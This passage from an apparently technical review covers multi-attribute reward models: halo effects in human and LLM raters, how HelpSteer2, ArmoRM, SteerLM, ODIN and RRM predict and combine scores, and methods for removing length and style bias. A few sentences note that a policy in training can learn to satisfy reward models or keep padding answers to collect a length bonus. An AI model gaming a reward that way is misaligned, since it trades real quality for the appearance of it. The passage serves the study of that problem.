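$$R = \frac{3\kappa}{1+2\kappa}$$

After filtering, kappa is 0.793 for correctness and 0.791 for helpfulness, and both give a reliability of about 0.92. To estimate the correlation without random error, the second formula divides the observed correlation by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

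$$\frac{0.943}{\sqrt{0.920 \times 0.919}} \approx 1.03$$

No correlation can exceed 1, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The calculation assumes that kappa is a fair measure of one rater's reliability, that different raters make independent errors, and that errors in the correctness scores are unrelated to errors in the helpfulness scores. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because the same people gave both scores. A mistake that affects both scores strengthens the correlation instead of weakening it.

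A rater can judge each attribute separately and still make one mistake that affects both scores. A rater who overlooks an invented fact will give the answer too much credit for correctness and, quite reasonably, for helpfulness as well. Shared errors like these could come from a halo effect, but they could also come from raters not checking the facts.

The figure is only slightly above 1, and it would fall to 1.00 if kappa were 0.85 instead of 0.79. But even a value of 1.00 would mean that correctness and helpfulness were the same quality apart from random error, although HelpSteer2's guidelines include answers that should get different scores for the two.

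Filtering and rounding probably make 1.03 an underestimate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes the released labels as the rounded mean of the three ratings that agreed most. Choosing ratings because they agree makes raters look more reliable than they are. Using the kappas from before the final filtering, about 0.71, would give a result of about 1.07, although this combines them with a correlation from filtered data. Rounding adds a small error to both scores, which would normally lower their correlation, so unrounded averages would probably give a higher result too. If the published correlation describes individual ratings rather than averages, the ceiling falls to 0.79 and the result rises to 1.19.

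The same calculation gives an estimated correlation with helpfulness of 0.62 for coherence, 0.23 for complexity and 0.07 for verbosity. The raters scored these attributes along with correctness, so they could clearly separate some attributes from helpfulness. Perhaps a rater who likes an answer is tempted to raise its correctness score but has no obvious reason to call it more or less wordy.

### Language models as raters

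Many datasets now use LLM judges instead of people, and an early test found that such judges could be much worse at separating attributes. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, all in one output. Consistency meant factual agreement with the article, a form of correctness. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores.

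Part of this difference may arise because people gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and scores that vary little tend to have low correlations. But GPT-4's coherence score could also plausibly have influenced its consistency score, creating an artificial link between them. GPT-4 scored coherence first, and a language model produces one word or number at a time, with everything it has already written influencing what comes next.

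Stureborg and colleagues tested whether attributes are judged independently by changing the order in which GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, scored them. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and experts' scores was 0.400 when it scored coherence first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. Earlier scores therefore seem to make later ones somewhat less accurate.

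Feuer and colleagues found a similar problem with four somewhat newer judges, including GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges compared answers to 500 difficult prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Although the judges were instructed not to mix the criteria, rank correlations between most criteria were above 0.93. Conciseness correlated less with the others, but it had little effect on the judges' overall verdicts.

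A halo effect does not fully explain these results. If a general impression had shaped every score, the criterion scores should predict the overall verdict well. They explained about 74 per cent of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini, but only about 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning step. High correlations can also be legitimate, since a strong model may well write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled than a weak model's.

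Rao and Callison-Burch tested newer judges on the HelpSteer2 ratings. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 90 answers on four criteria, one criterion at a time. Their scores exactly matched the human labels 39 to 55 per cent of the time. A baseline that gave every answer the same scores matched 60 per cent of the labels. Exact matching is a harsh test, because a judge that ranks answers well but consistently scores them one point too low will fail it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an LLM judge's attribute scores as a substitute for human ones.

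### Comparing the halo in judges and people

A fair test for a halo effect must first control for real differences in quality. Sunkavalli (2026) attempted this with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*. He preregistered his hypotheses, then had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese essays on five writing skills and 1,400 English essays on overall quality.

To measure the halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score. If a judge scores both the grammar and the argument of an essay higher than the model predicts, both residuals are positive. When residuals for different skills rise and fall together across many essays, the judge's scores share something that the model can't explain. Sunkavalli counts the average correlation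 between these residuals as halo.

This correlation averaged 0.264 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.148 for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The difference narrowly passed the threshold Sunkavalli had set in advance, which suggested a stronger halo effect in the judges. But the two averages come from different essays, languages and scoring scales.

He therefore had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the scores together.

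| | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English essay set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English essay set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the judges show more halo than trained human raters. He considers the question unresolved because this check was not part of the registered plan and he ran it only after he knew the first result. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters' values ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when he analysed them alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he analysed them with the judges.

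Sunkavalli's results are consistent with those of Stureborg and colleagues, who measured ordinary correlations, which also reflect real differences in quality. In Sunkavalli's data, too, the judges' ordinary correlations on the Portuguese essays were between 0.48 and 0.79, much higher than the residual ones. A high correlation between two of a judge's scores is therefore poor evidence of a halo until someone has compared it with the correlation between careful human raters' scores on the same answers.

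### Rating each attribute separately

If scores influence one another because a rater gives them together, collecting them separately should reduce that influence. Ito and Kashima tested this with crowdworkers in Japan, who rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Workers gave one rating per task in one condition and all five at once in the other.

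The scores that a worker gave the same text varied more from criterion to criterion when the ratings were separate.

| | Rated separately | Rated together | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across criteria, reviews | 0.538 | 0.338 | 37% |
| Variance across criteria, profiles | 0.558 | 0.404 | 28% |
| Variance across texts, reviews | 0.947 | 0.744 | 21% |
| Variance across texts, profiles | 1.019 | 0.907 | 11% |

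The last two rows show that workers also distinguished less between different texts when they rated all the criteria together. Some of the reduction must therefore come from a general preference for middling scores. But the scores for different criteria moved closer together than this preference alone would explain, as expected from a halo effect.

Greater variance does not always mean greater accuracy, because workers gave their separate ratings on different days and may have applied different standards each time. Some workers also took part in several of the single-criterion tasks or in both conditions. Ito and Kashima acknowledge that separate ratings cannot completely remove the halo effect, since someone who rates only readability can still form an impression of the whole text. Separate ratings also cost more. Ito and Kashima paid 10 cents for five single ratings of a text and 5 cents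 for one combined task.

A cheaper option is to collect the ratings together and correct them afterwards. Ito and Kashima built a statistical model that estimates each worker's general impression of a text and corrects for it. They treated the average of 100 separate ratings as the true score. With five workers per review, their full model raised the correlation between estimated and true general quality from 0.338 to 0.423. The results for individual criteria were less consistent, and for writing style the same model lowered the correlation from 0.516 to 0.332. A reward model with separate heads requires estimates of single attributes, so the correction is not yet a dependable replacement for separate ratings.

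With an LLM judge, separate rating means one call per attribute, so the judge never sees its other scores. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was also outside the registered plan, but it suggests that about half of the measured halo came from scoring the skills in the same call. The rest may come from an impression that the judge forms again each time it reads the essay, or from real patterns in the essays that the statistical model doesn't capture.

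Less halo does not guarantee more accurate scores. When Feuer and colleagues had their judges score one criterion at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Rao and Callison-Burch examined whether different judges make the same mistakes, using 84 cases in which Jev, a commercial classifier that scores answers without writing any text, was confident but disagreed with the human label. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong score in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts when they judged each criterion separately, barely below the 96.8 per cent when they judged all criteria together. Independent errors would have produced about 50 per cent in both cases. Human raters had themselves disagreed on most of the cases with several ratings, so some of these "errors" may reflect questionable labels.

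Separate rating also does not remove the effect of tone. It can stop a high coherence score from raising the correctness score, but the person or model judging correctness still reads the same confident sentences. Ito and Kashima's criteria did not include factual accuracy, and Sunkavalli's essay scales measure writing skills, so neither study shows whether separate rating would help raters find the errors that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed.

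## How a reward model predicts several attributes and combines them

After people rate a set of answers, developers train a reward model to predict the ratings new answers would get. The most direct method is regression, in which the model learns to output the raters' numerical scores. NVIDIA used regression for the reward models it trained on HelpSteer2, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Other groups have changed how the model predicts the scores, how it combines them, or both.

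### From the last token to five scores

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. It processes the text from left to right, so the list for the last token of an answer can reflect the whole prompt and answer. A chatbot uses this list to choose the next token, while a regression reward model uses it to predict ratings.

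In Nemotron-4-340B, the list has 18,432 numbers, and the final layer turns it into a probability for each of 256,000 possible tokens. To make the reward model, NVIDIA replaced this layer with a linear layer that has five outputs, one for each HelpSteer attribute:

$$\hat r_k = w_k \cdot h(x,y), \qquad k = 1,\dots,5$$

Here *h* is the list of numbers for the last token, and *w_k* is an equally long list of learned weights for attribute *k*. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The five heads together have about 92,000 weights, compared with 4.7 billion in the layer they replace, so nearly all the processing of the answer happens in the network they share.

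Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted scores and the raters' scores *r*:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat r_k - r_k\big)^2\right]$$

If raters give an answer 3 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, and the heads predict 3.5 and 3, the squared errors are 0.25 and 1, so training would adjust the correctness head more strongly.

The loss gives the five attributes the same weight, but some attributes' scores vary more than others. If a model always predicted the average score for each attribute, its mean squared error on that attribute would equal the variance of the ratings. By this measure, helpfulness and correctness account for more than two-thirds of the error that training on HelpSteer2 can remove, while complexity and verbosity account for less than a quarter. Training therefore shapes the shared network mainly around helpfulness and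 correctness, the two attributes that are hardest to tell apart.

The loss doesn't make the heads rely on different evidence, so the correctness head can also learn any bias in the raters' correctness scores, such as a preference for confident answers.

### Regression and Bradley–Terry scores

A Bradley–Terry reward model can use the same network with a single output. Only the differences between its scores matter, so their zero point can shift from one prompt to the next. *HelpSteer2* points out that an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another. Regression scores keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a predicted correctness of 1.2 is low on any prompt.

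Wang and colleagues also argue that regression models should separate helpfulness from length better than pairwise models do. A model trained only on which answer won may treat length as a sign of quality, while one that also has to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish the two.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because scoring verbosity with a separate head doesn't stop the helpfulness head from using length as well. If raters had consistently favoured long answers, the helpfulness head would have learned to do the same. The low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 probably does more to prevent this than the extra head does. Nemotron's results on RM-Bench test the claim more directly.

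### A separate model for each kind of error

Instead of giving one network several outputs, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained three small reward models. The task was to answer questions using passages supplied with them. Annotators marked the errors in each answer, and each reward model learned to find one kind:

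| Reward model | What it scores | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Each part of a sentence | 69.6% | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Each sentence | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Missing information | The whole answer | 70.9% (on pairs of answers) | 0.3 |

The models for irrelevance and for facts score a piece of text +1 if it has no error and −1 if it does. The model for missing information gives a Bradley–Terry score. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives each reward, multiplied by its weight, at the end of the text it applies to. Unlike a single score for the whole answer, these rewards identify which sentence was wrong.

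Separate models can also take different inputs. The fact model takes the passages along with the answer, but the relevance model's input leaves out the passages. A correctness head given only a prompt with no reference text has to rely on what its network learned in training.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on the same workers' overall preferences, and it predicted only 57.2 per cent of those preferences correctly. Annotators agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better overall, so part of the difference probably comes from clearer labels.

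The three rewards still affected one another once the policy trained on them. Wu and colleagues changed the weight of the relevance model and left the other two alone:

| Relevance weight | Answer length, compared with a weight of 0.3 | Parts of sentences without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 111% | 42.5% | 86.0% |

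A heavier penalty for irrelevant text made the answers shorter but less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the policy from using the passages, which were its source of correct facts. The percentages come from the reward models, so they may partly reflect the policy learning to satisfy those models. But the researchers also read 30 examples, and 24 followed the same pattern.

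Removing the fact model altogether lowered the share of sentences without factual errors to 64.0 per cent, below the 73.5 per cent from before reinforcement learning, while the relevance score rose. In an overall comparison, annotators preferred the policy trained on all three rewards in 30.5 per cent of cases and the policy trained on overall preferences in 24.5 per cent. The policy in these experiments was T5-large, a small model even in 2023, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to current assistants.

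### A weighted sum

To turn the attribute scores of the HelpSteer2 model built on Llama 3 70B into a single reward, Wang and colleagues used

$$R = 0.65\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.8\,\text{correctness} + 0.45\,\text{coherence}$$

Complexity and verbosity have no weight, so the policy gains nothing directly from writing longer or more technical answers. Consider two invented answers to the same prompt:

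| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.21 + 2.88 + 1.71 = 6.80 |
| Answer B | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.405 + 2.24 + 1.755 = 6.40 |

Answer B has higher scores for helpfulness and coherence, but A has the higher weighted sum because it is 0.8 points ahead on correctness. A model that scored helpfulness alone would rank B higher. To make B win here, a developer would have to raise the weight on helpfulness from 0.65 to almost 2.

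Because the formula is a weighted sum, a gain on one attribute can still offset a loss on another. With these weights, gaining about 1.2 points of helpfulness makes up for losing one point of correctness. A gate would prevent this for style by counting the style score only if the answer passed a correctness check.

Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best distinguished the better answers from the worse ones on RewardBench. The weights therefore reflect which answers are labeled better in RewardBench, so the benchmark is not an entirely independent test of the weighted score.

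### When two attributes move together

The choice of weights matters much less when two scores nearly always rise and fall together. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 and almost the same spread. By the standard formula for the correlation of sums, 0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness has a correlation of 0.98 with helpfulness alone, compared with 0.63 if the two attributes were unrelated. Swapping the two weights would produce a sum that has a correlation above 0.999 with the original.

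The weights matter only when an answer's helpfulness and correctness scores differ, which is rare. In HelpSteer2, correctness averages 0.1 points above helpfulness, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.43, calculated from the published figures. Answer B's correctness is 0.9 points below its helpfulness, about 2.3 standard deviations from the average difference.

But a separate correctness score is meant to catch answers like B, which people like despite their errors. If these answers earn high rewards, a policy in training may also produce them more often than they occur in the dataset.

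### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are also the same for every prompt, although safety matters more for a question about poisons than for an arithmetic problem. The reward model ArmoRM instead sets new weights for each prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, a university group separate from the one at NVIDIA, introduced it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024).

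ArmoRM predicts 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets, including all five from HelpSteer, four specific qualities and an overall score from UltraFeedback, and several for code. The researchers rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. No answer had all 19 ratings, so they ignored the missing ones during training. They kept HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness as separate attributes because people had rated correctness and GPT-4 had rated truthfulness, under different instructions.

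One such model uses the main network of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with eight billion parameters, unchanged. Only the linear layer on top was trained, which took so little computation that it ran on an ordinary processor. But the attribute heads can use only what the network learned from overall preferences. If the network had lost the information needed to distinguish a false answer from a true one, a new linear layer could not restore it.

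Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose each λ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across the answers in UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.5 for helpfulness, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.80 and a verbosity score of 0.60 drops to 0.50. A shorter answer with scores of 0.75 and 0.30 drops only to 0.60, so it now ranks higher. The correction removes only the average link with length in one dataset. It can penalise answers that need to be long, and it doesn't correct for tone or formatting.

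Finally, a small network reads the prompt, but not the answer, and assigns each attribute a weight. The weights cannot be negative and always add up to 1. The researchers trained this network with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten datasets of paired answers, so it learned the weights that best reproduced the choices made by people and language models. The combined score therefore still depends on overall preferences. If better-presented answers tended to win for some kinds of prompt, the network could learn to give more weight to attributes that reflect presentation.

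ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its main network. On the benchmark's hardest chat questions, the score rose from 65.1 to 76.8. But ArmoRM also learned from additional data, and the published results don't include a version with fixed weights, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the prompt-dependent weights.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward, a single-score model of the same size. It estimated the directions in each network's internal numbers that correspond to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and measured how closely they align, on a scale where 0 means two directions are unrelated and 1 means they are the same. The values ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork-Reward and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so ArmoRM's many outputs did not make these qualities independent inside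 the network.

In ArmoRM, the parts of the network that contributed most to the score differed more from one quality to another. This suggests some specialisation, but Nadaf also found that a part's contribution poorly predicted what happened when he replaced its activity. The replacement test used only one pair of answers per quality.

### Asking for attribute values instead of adding them up

SteerLM, a training method from NVIDIA, gives the policy target values for each attribute instead of combining the scores in a weighted sum. As *HelpSteer* describes, developers train a model to predict attribute scores and use it to label a large collection of prompts and answers. They then train the policy to reproduce each answer from the prompt and the answer's scores. For example, if an answer is labeled "correctness 1, verbosity 4", the policy learns to write that kind of answer when given those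 values.

After training, a developer requests a value for each attribute. For the original HelpSteer model, NVIDIA set every attribute to 4. For the HelpSteer2 version, NVIDIA kept 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but found that 2 worked better for complexity and verbosity, because answers in the new dataset were about three times as long as those in the original.

This makes it easy to change style without deciding how much correctness each point of style is worth. Requesting a correctness of 4 makes the policy more likely to write the kind of answer that the attribute model scores highly, but it doesn't give the policy any new knowledge, and errors in those scores still affect the result. The policy also has few examples to imitate if the requested combination is rare in the data.

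The original method does not check whether the policy's answers have the requested values. SteerLM 2.0, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2, adds further training towards the distribution

$$P(y\mid a,x) \propto P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)$$

where *a* stands for the requested values. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two answers, and the reward model gives one a 60 per cent chance of having the requested values and the other a 20 per cent chance. If these are the only two possibilities, the target probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent. In practice, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained the policy to favour those that best matched the request.

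Results for SteerLM from outside NVIDIA are limited. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback (2024)* describes a reimplementation that drifted far from its starting model, although it differed from the original in several ways. *Steerable by Design (2026)*, a paper on controlling language models, still uses the method for comparison, with a baseline that lists attributes and their levels before the question, as SteerLM does.

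### What HelpSteer2 achieved in 2024

The Llama 3 70B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The same base model scored 73.9 after training on HH-RLHF, a much larger set of paired comparisons from Anthropic. On the hardest chat questions, where random guessing would score about 50, the HelpSteer2 model scored 80.3 and the HH-RLHF model scored 54.6. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a larger model trained on HelpSteer2, scored 92.0 and led the benchmark in June 2024.

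The datasets differ in much more than format, so these scores don't show that predicting attributes works better than learning from pairs. The same base model scored only 66.1 after training on the first HelpSteer dataset, which has the same five attributes, and that was lower than its score with HH-RLHF. Better answers and more careful ratings probably explain much of HelpSteer2's lead.

Wang and colleagues then used the reward model to train policies, also built on Llama 3 70B. They measured correctness with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A policy scores well if it gives high probability to the true options. They measured helpfulness with MT Bench, where GPT-4 rates written answers out of 10.

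| Training | TruthfulQA | MT Bench | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers only | 0.6025 | 7.96 | 1,514 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 pairs | 0.6321 | 8.04 | 1,532 |
| A further round of DPO | 0.6328 | 8.09 | 1,492 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5629 | 8.13 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM | 0.5919 | 8.17 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 0.5913 | 8.28 | 1,472 |

Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum made the policy more helpful according to GPT-4 but lowered its TruthfulQA score by 0.04. DPO raised the TruthfulQA score by 0.03. None of the methods made answers much longer.

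Wang and colleagues suspect that the fall happened because HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice questions, so reinforcement learning did not reward the policy for keeping its skill at answering them, and the policy could lose it. They chose the DPO pairs by helpfulness alone, and they attribute DPO's gain to the fact that the more helpful answer was usually also the more correct one.

They did not test either explanation. The lack of multiple-choice questions in the HelpSteer2 prompts cannot fully explain the fall in the TruthfulQA score, because DPO also trained on those prompts and its score rose. The weighted sum alone cannot explain it either, because the further round of DPO used the same sum to pick the best and worst of ten answers, and the TruthfulQA score held steady. The cause may be how reinforcement learning uses the sum, for instance how far it moves the policy.

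The fall also does not prove that the policy wrote more false statements, because TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version tests how a model ranks options that someone else wrote. Wang and colleagues did not check the facts in the policy's own answers, and they gave no margin of error for these scores.

### One attribute, five attributes or pairs

A fairer comparison of the designs has to use the same prompts and answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) made this possible by releasing preferences that NVIDIA had collected alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. After scoring both answers to a prompt, raters chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

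The preferences mostly agreed with the helpfulness scores, but when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In their "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss, they multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to how strong the preference was, so that stronger preferences had more influence.

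| What the model learned from | RewardBench | Hardest chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Pairs, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Pairs, scaled Bradley–Terry loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs with the scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Predicting all five attributes did not beat predicting helpfulness alone, but the difference is small. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score near 93 has a standard error of at least half a point from chance alone. Training on ratings and training on preference pairs worked about equally well once the pairwise loss accounted for the strength of each preference. Using both worked best, and a further adjustment to the combined model's weights raised its score to 94.1.

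The result is unsurprising, since helpfulness ratings already contain most of the information in the correctness ratings, and RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better answer overall. It doesn't test whether a correctness score stays the same when only the style of an answer changes. Wang and colleagues note that a single helpfulness score is also simpler, because developers don't have to choose weights or deal with conflicts between attributes. The main reason to predict five attributes is that developers can inspect and adjust them separately, which is useful only if the scores measure different things.

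Regression also lets a developer discard all training answers below a fixed score, because its predictions usually stay between 0 and 4. The combined model's final version scored RewardBench answers between −33.50 and 2.65, and these scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

The final version also served as the reward for training a new policy. Reinforcement learning with the REINFORCE algorithm lengthened the average answer from 1,729 to 2,200 characters, while answers from the policy trained on HelpSteer2's weighted sum had stayed about the same length. The two projects used different starting models and algorithms, so the reward design may not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was useful, because the policy also did well on a benchmark that corrects for length. But they warn that the language model judging that benchmark may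 have been too weak to assess such answers.

The combined design led RewardBench on 1 October 2024, but there is no clear leader in 2026. NVIDIA's later projects moved towards overall preferences from specialists and yes-or-no judgements on named principles. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) kept HelpSteer2's five attributes but used GPT-5.4 instead of a trained reward model to score them. The answer-quality part of their reward is the plain average of helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and leaves out complexity and verbosity. They aimed to teach small models to predict a judge's scores, not to find the best reward design, so their results cannot rank this average against the combined design or ArmoRM.

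## Methods for removing style from the quality score

Style can still affect the quality score when it has its own attribute head, because all the heads take the same network output as input. Researchers have therefore tried to remove style from the quality score directly. Most of this work targets length, which is far easier to measure than tone.

### Learning a length score and discarding it

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their training data contained only preferences between answers, so the two outputs had to explain those preferences together. The usual Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum:

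$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w) - r^Q(x,y_l) - r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Another term pushes length out of the quality output and into the length output:

$$L_L = \big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

Here ℓ is the number of tokens in an answer and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length output has a correlation of 1 with ℓ and the quality output has a correlation of 0 with ℓ. A final term penalises overlap between the weights of the two outputs. After training the reward model, developers discard the length output and train the policy on the quality output.

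Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023, on 22,065 pairs from Open Assistant. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to below 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. The accuracy figures look less reassuring when split by length.

| Held-out pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality output |
|---|---|---|
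| Raters chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Raters chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The quality output still favoured longer answers more than the raters did. When raters chose the shorter answer, it agreed with them less than half the time. Raters chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs. From these figures, the quality output must have favoured the longer answer in about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model.

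This is probably because the loss measures correlation across answers to different prompts, while a preference compares two answers to the same prompt. For example, if simple questions have short answers that score well, this can hide a tendency to favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

GPT-4 and eight student raters preferred answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers of similar average length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model. The ODIN policies also scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but this difference is too small to show much about correctness.

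### Subtracting style by regression

Regression can estimate how much style contributes to people's choices. Chatbot Arena uses it for style control, an adjustment to its ranking of language models. The method adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

The β values are the strengths of the two language models. Each *z* is the difference between their answers in one style feature, such as length or the number of headings, and γ measures how strongly that feature affects votes. The regression estimates all these values at once, and the adjusted ranking uses only β. If model A's β is 0.2 higher than model B's and its longer answers add another 0.3, the formula predicts that A wins 62 per cent of votes. If both models' answers were the same length, the prediction would fall to 55 per cent.

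A similar subtraction can correct a reward, as ArmoRM does with its verbosity score. The simplest version is a length penalty, which deducts a fixed amount for each token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

Chen and colleagues found that this penalty improved policies, though less than ODIN did. One difficulty is that α stays fixed while the relationship between reward and length changes as the policy learns to write different answers.

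AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a policy's answers with GPT-4's, uses regression to correct its win rates for length. The correction can reverse a ranking. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained one policy with an ordinary reward model and another with their own version of ODIN. The ordinary model's policy won 41.1 per cent of comparisons and the ODIN policy won 37.1 per cent, but after the correction the figures were 33.5 and 48.3 per cent. The ODIN policy's answers were about a third shorter, which had lowered its uncorrected win rate. The corrected figures estimate what the LLM judge would choose if length played no part, not whether the answers are true.

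### Useful detail and padding

Discarding a length output and subtracting a length term both treat the link between length and preference as noise, but raters may also prefer longer answers because they contain more of what the user needs.

Suppose the true quality of answers has a correlation of 0.3 with their length. Squaring this gives 0.09, so length accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in quality. A correction that removes everything linear in length from the score discards that 9 per cent too. Even if the score was otherwise perfect, its correlation with true quality would then be

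$$\sqrt{1 - 0.3^2} \approx 0.954$$

If quality and length are normally distributed, such a score would rank about one in ten random pairs incorrectly, mostly pairs of similar quality.

Whether the correction is worth this loss depends on the size of the bias. Measure quality *q* and length ℓ in standard deviations, and suppose that the uncorrected score is

$$r = q + c\,\ell$$

where *c* is an undeserved bonus for length. Removing everything linear in length gives a correlation of 0.954 with true quality, whatever the value of *c*. The uncorrected score does worse than that only if *c* is above about 0.37. If the bonus is smaller, the correction does more damage than the bias. This calculation concerns the ranking of a fixed set of answers, however. A policy in training can keep adding words to collect the bonus, so a smaller bias may justify a correction there.

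The ideal correction would subtract only *c*, but *c* can't be determined from ratings alone. If ratings follow the formula above, regressing them on length gives a slope of 0.3 + *c*, which mixes useful detail with bias. A slope of 0.5 could come from 0.3 of useful detail and 0.2 of bias, or from 0.5 of useful detail and no bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment showed the same difficulty with correlated qualities, and Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove that it can also arise with surface features such as length. A length count also treats all words alike. In an answer about a medicine, an extra 15-word sentence may warn of a dangerous interaction or repeat the dosage.

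Rewriting an answer in a controlled way can separate the effect of style on its score from the effect of substance. Adding a repeated sentence to a short answer about a medicine changes only its length, so any increase in the score must be bias. Replacing a warning in an answer with a repeated sentence of the same length removes substance, so the score should fall. Because the edit determines the right label, nobody has to guess why a rater preferred one answer. But this works only if the edit changes nothing else, and a language model asked to pad an answer may also introduce a mistake.

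### Training on altered pairs

RRM, short for "robust reward model", uses a cheaper technique that rearranges existing answers instead of rewriting them. Liu, Xiong and colleagues took each prompt with its winning and losing answer and borrowed four answers from two other prompts. They then labelled the new pairs by three rules:

- Each of the prompt's own answers beats each borrowed answer, which gives eight pairs.
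- Any two borrowed answers tie, which gives six pairs.
- The prompt's own two answers keep their original label.

An answer borrowed from a different question is ranked below one that addresses the question, even if the borrowed answer is long and full of bold type. A reward model that relies on formatting therefore gets many of these pairs wrong, and training has to change it. The researchers kept new pairs that were difficult for an ordinary reward model, which increased the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

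| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Hardest chat questions | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

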